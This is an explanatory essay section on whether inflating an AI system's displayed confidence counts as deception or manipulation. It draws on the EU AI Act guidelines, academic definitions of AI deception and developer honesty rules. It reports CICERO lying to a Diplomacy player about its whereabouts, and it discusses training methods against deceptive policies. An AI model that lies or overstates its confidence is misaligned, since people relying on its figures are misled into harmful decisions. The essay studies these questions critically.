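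The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that deceptive techniques involve presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. Nobody has to intend this. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to help people live healthily, but which encourages some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban can cover the chatbot if the provider failed to take suitable precautions. Likewise, a designer who raised an AI's stated confidence from 80% to 90% for users' own good could not rely on good intentions as a defence.

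Subliminal and manipulative techniques need not involve false information. The Commission says that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases and other weaknesses. Showing 90% to cataloguers who accept any figure beginning with a nine might therefore be manipulative, whatever they believe. It is harder to say that the threshold reader is manipulated, because she understands the software's rule and makes a sensible choice about her own time.

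The auction house would probably escape the ban because the harm is too small. When a cataloguer who takes the confidence figure literally skips the specialist, her department loses an average of £4 per painting. The Commission considers how many people are affected and how small effects add up, but it expects the harm to each person to be material. In a hospital, a false confidence figure of 90% that led clinicians to skip a biopsy could easily cause serious enough harm. Because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

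Under the guidelines, openness helps a designer more than good intentions do. For example, a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if users know about the techniques and freely consent. The cautious display in the blood-cell experiment improved novices' calibration. A similar argument might protect it if a hospital told trainees that it had altered the confidence figures for teaching and kept the calibrated ones available.

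The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), calls the guidelines non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that authorities had announced no enforcement action over the banned practices.

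### What AI researchers count as deception

When AI researchers ask whether a system deceives, they face the question of whether it has beliefs or intentions at all. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid this question by looking for patterns of behaviour. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. One of their examples is CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. When another player asked where it had been during a ten-minute outage, CICERO replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues count this as a lie without first proving that CICERO wanted anything, because false statements of this kind help to win the game.

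The adjusted display easily meets part of this definition. The same function alters every estimate, so it systematically causes false beliefs in readers who take the number literally. It is less clear that the designer is pursuing an outcome other than the truth. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their adjustment to help users give more correct final answers, which is a way of seeking the truth. But Park and colleagues at one point describe the outcome as something other than *saying* what is true, and a designer who shows an estimate of 80% as 90% is clearly pursuing such an outcome. A designer who wants only more reliance meets the condition on either wording.

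Neither wording covers cases where reliance changes without a false belief. Park and colleagues also write that false beliefs caused by AI are "easily observed". This seems too optimistic for confidence displays, because the slider experiments could not separate stronger beliefs from a greater willingness to bet.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) turns a definition into a test that a computer can run. The test takes a model of a situation with a sender S, a target T and a proposition φ, and reports deception if, in any setting of the model,

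- S intends to cause T's decision,
- T believes φ,
- S does not believe φ, and
- φ is false.

The first condition requires an intention about the target's decision, not her belief. In the auction house case, let φ be "the system's estimate is 90%". The designer intends the literal reader to skip the specialist. She believes φ, the designer doesn't, and φ is false. He can't defend himself by saying he cares only about reliance, because reliance is what the condition requires him to intend.

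By this test, the designer has not deceived the threshold reader, even if she idly assumes that the estimate is 90%. The test uses the definition of belief in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) by Ward and colleagues, which is based on behaviour. Roughly, someone believes φ if her decision depends on whether φ is true and she acts as she would if she had observed that it was. The threshold reader would still enter "Baroque" if she learned the real estimate, so she doesn't believe, in this sense, that the estimate is 90%.

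The result is different for the cataloguer who has learned from years of honest figures to accept every 90% without thinking. She would check the canvas if she knew the estimate was 80%, so by this definition she believes it is 90%, even if she has never formed an opinion about it. This result is sensible, and the definition suits people who test AI systems, because they can vary what a target observes and record what it does. The drawback is that the definition misses ordinary false beliefs that make no difference to a decision. A buyer who trusts the 90% but would also have skipped the specialist at 80% does not count as deceived.

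The same experiments also show why forbidding influence altogether would be a mistake. The researchers compared two ways of training a system not to deceive. Training with a shield based on the deception test produced the best honest policy in both of their examples. Path-specific objectives, which remove the system's incentive to influence the target by certain routes, worked in the first example. In the second, the system learned nothing useful because it could gain only by influencing the target. A confidence display is like the second example, since even an honest 80% is meant to influence what cataloguers do.

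Kenton and colleagues, in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), borrowed Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception from research on animal signals. This definition comes closest to counting a change in reliance alone as deception, since it counts the threshold reader as deceived whatever she believes. An evaluator could apply it to a log of what people did, if they could also establish what the signal meant and who benefited. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also draws on signalling theory, but it still defines deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system.

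In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), Tarsney instead calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning roughly that they had the relevant information and time to think about it. A statement is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse in those conditions. In those conditions, the literal reader would hold a credence of 0.80 and call the specialist, so the 90% is both deceptive and manipulative for her. The threshold reader would probably choose to enter "Baroque" if she knew that four in five such answers were correct, and the display led her towards that choice. On this account, a change in reliance alone can be manipulation, but only if the person would reject the resulting choice on reflection.

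That way of separating help from harm is attractive but difficult to test. Telling people the truth about a display isn't enough to show what they would choose in better conditions. For example, the participants whom Li and colleagues warned about an overconfident AI seem to have overcorrected.

### The rules developers set for their own models

AI developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. These rules can be stricter than a legal test, because a developer can forbid a behavior without proving that it harmed anyone. They can also be stricter than a definition of deception, because they can forbid attempts to deceive that fail.

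Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, Claude should be calibrated and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should not tell even white lies or try to create false impressions, including through true statements or selective emphasis. It should also avoid influencing people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

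These rules would forbid Claude from telling a cataloguer "90%" if its own estimate was 80%, whether she took the figure literally, discounted it or ignored it. If she discounted it, she would end up with a more accurate estimate, but Claude would still have conveyed more confidence than it had. The rule against understating confidence would also forbid showing 70% to make people more careful.

The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, had similar rules. By default, models should not mislead users by saying something untrue or by deliberately leaving out something that would materially change their understanding. They should mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does, and report their confidence accurately. This resembles the FTC's idea of materiality, because the duty to speak depends on what the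 user is likely to do. Developers could override the default against misleading users with explicit instructions. This exception clearly makes sense for games and role-play, but it would be hard to justify for a medical or cataloguing display whose users expect a real estimate.

Both documents mainly govern what the model itself says. If Claude reports 80% and the auction house's software then changes the figure to 90%, Claude has followed its honesty rules, but the cataloguer still sees a false figure. Anthropic's constitution also distinguishes Claude's own honesty from which tasks it should help with. If a designer asked Claude to write the code for the adjustment, Claude would have to consider whom the adjustment might harm, as it would with other requests. Helping with a labelled teaching display would be easier to justify than helping to hide the change from users.
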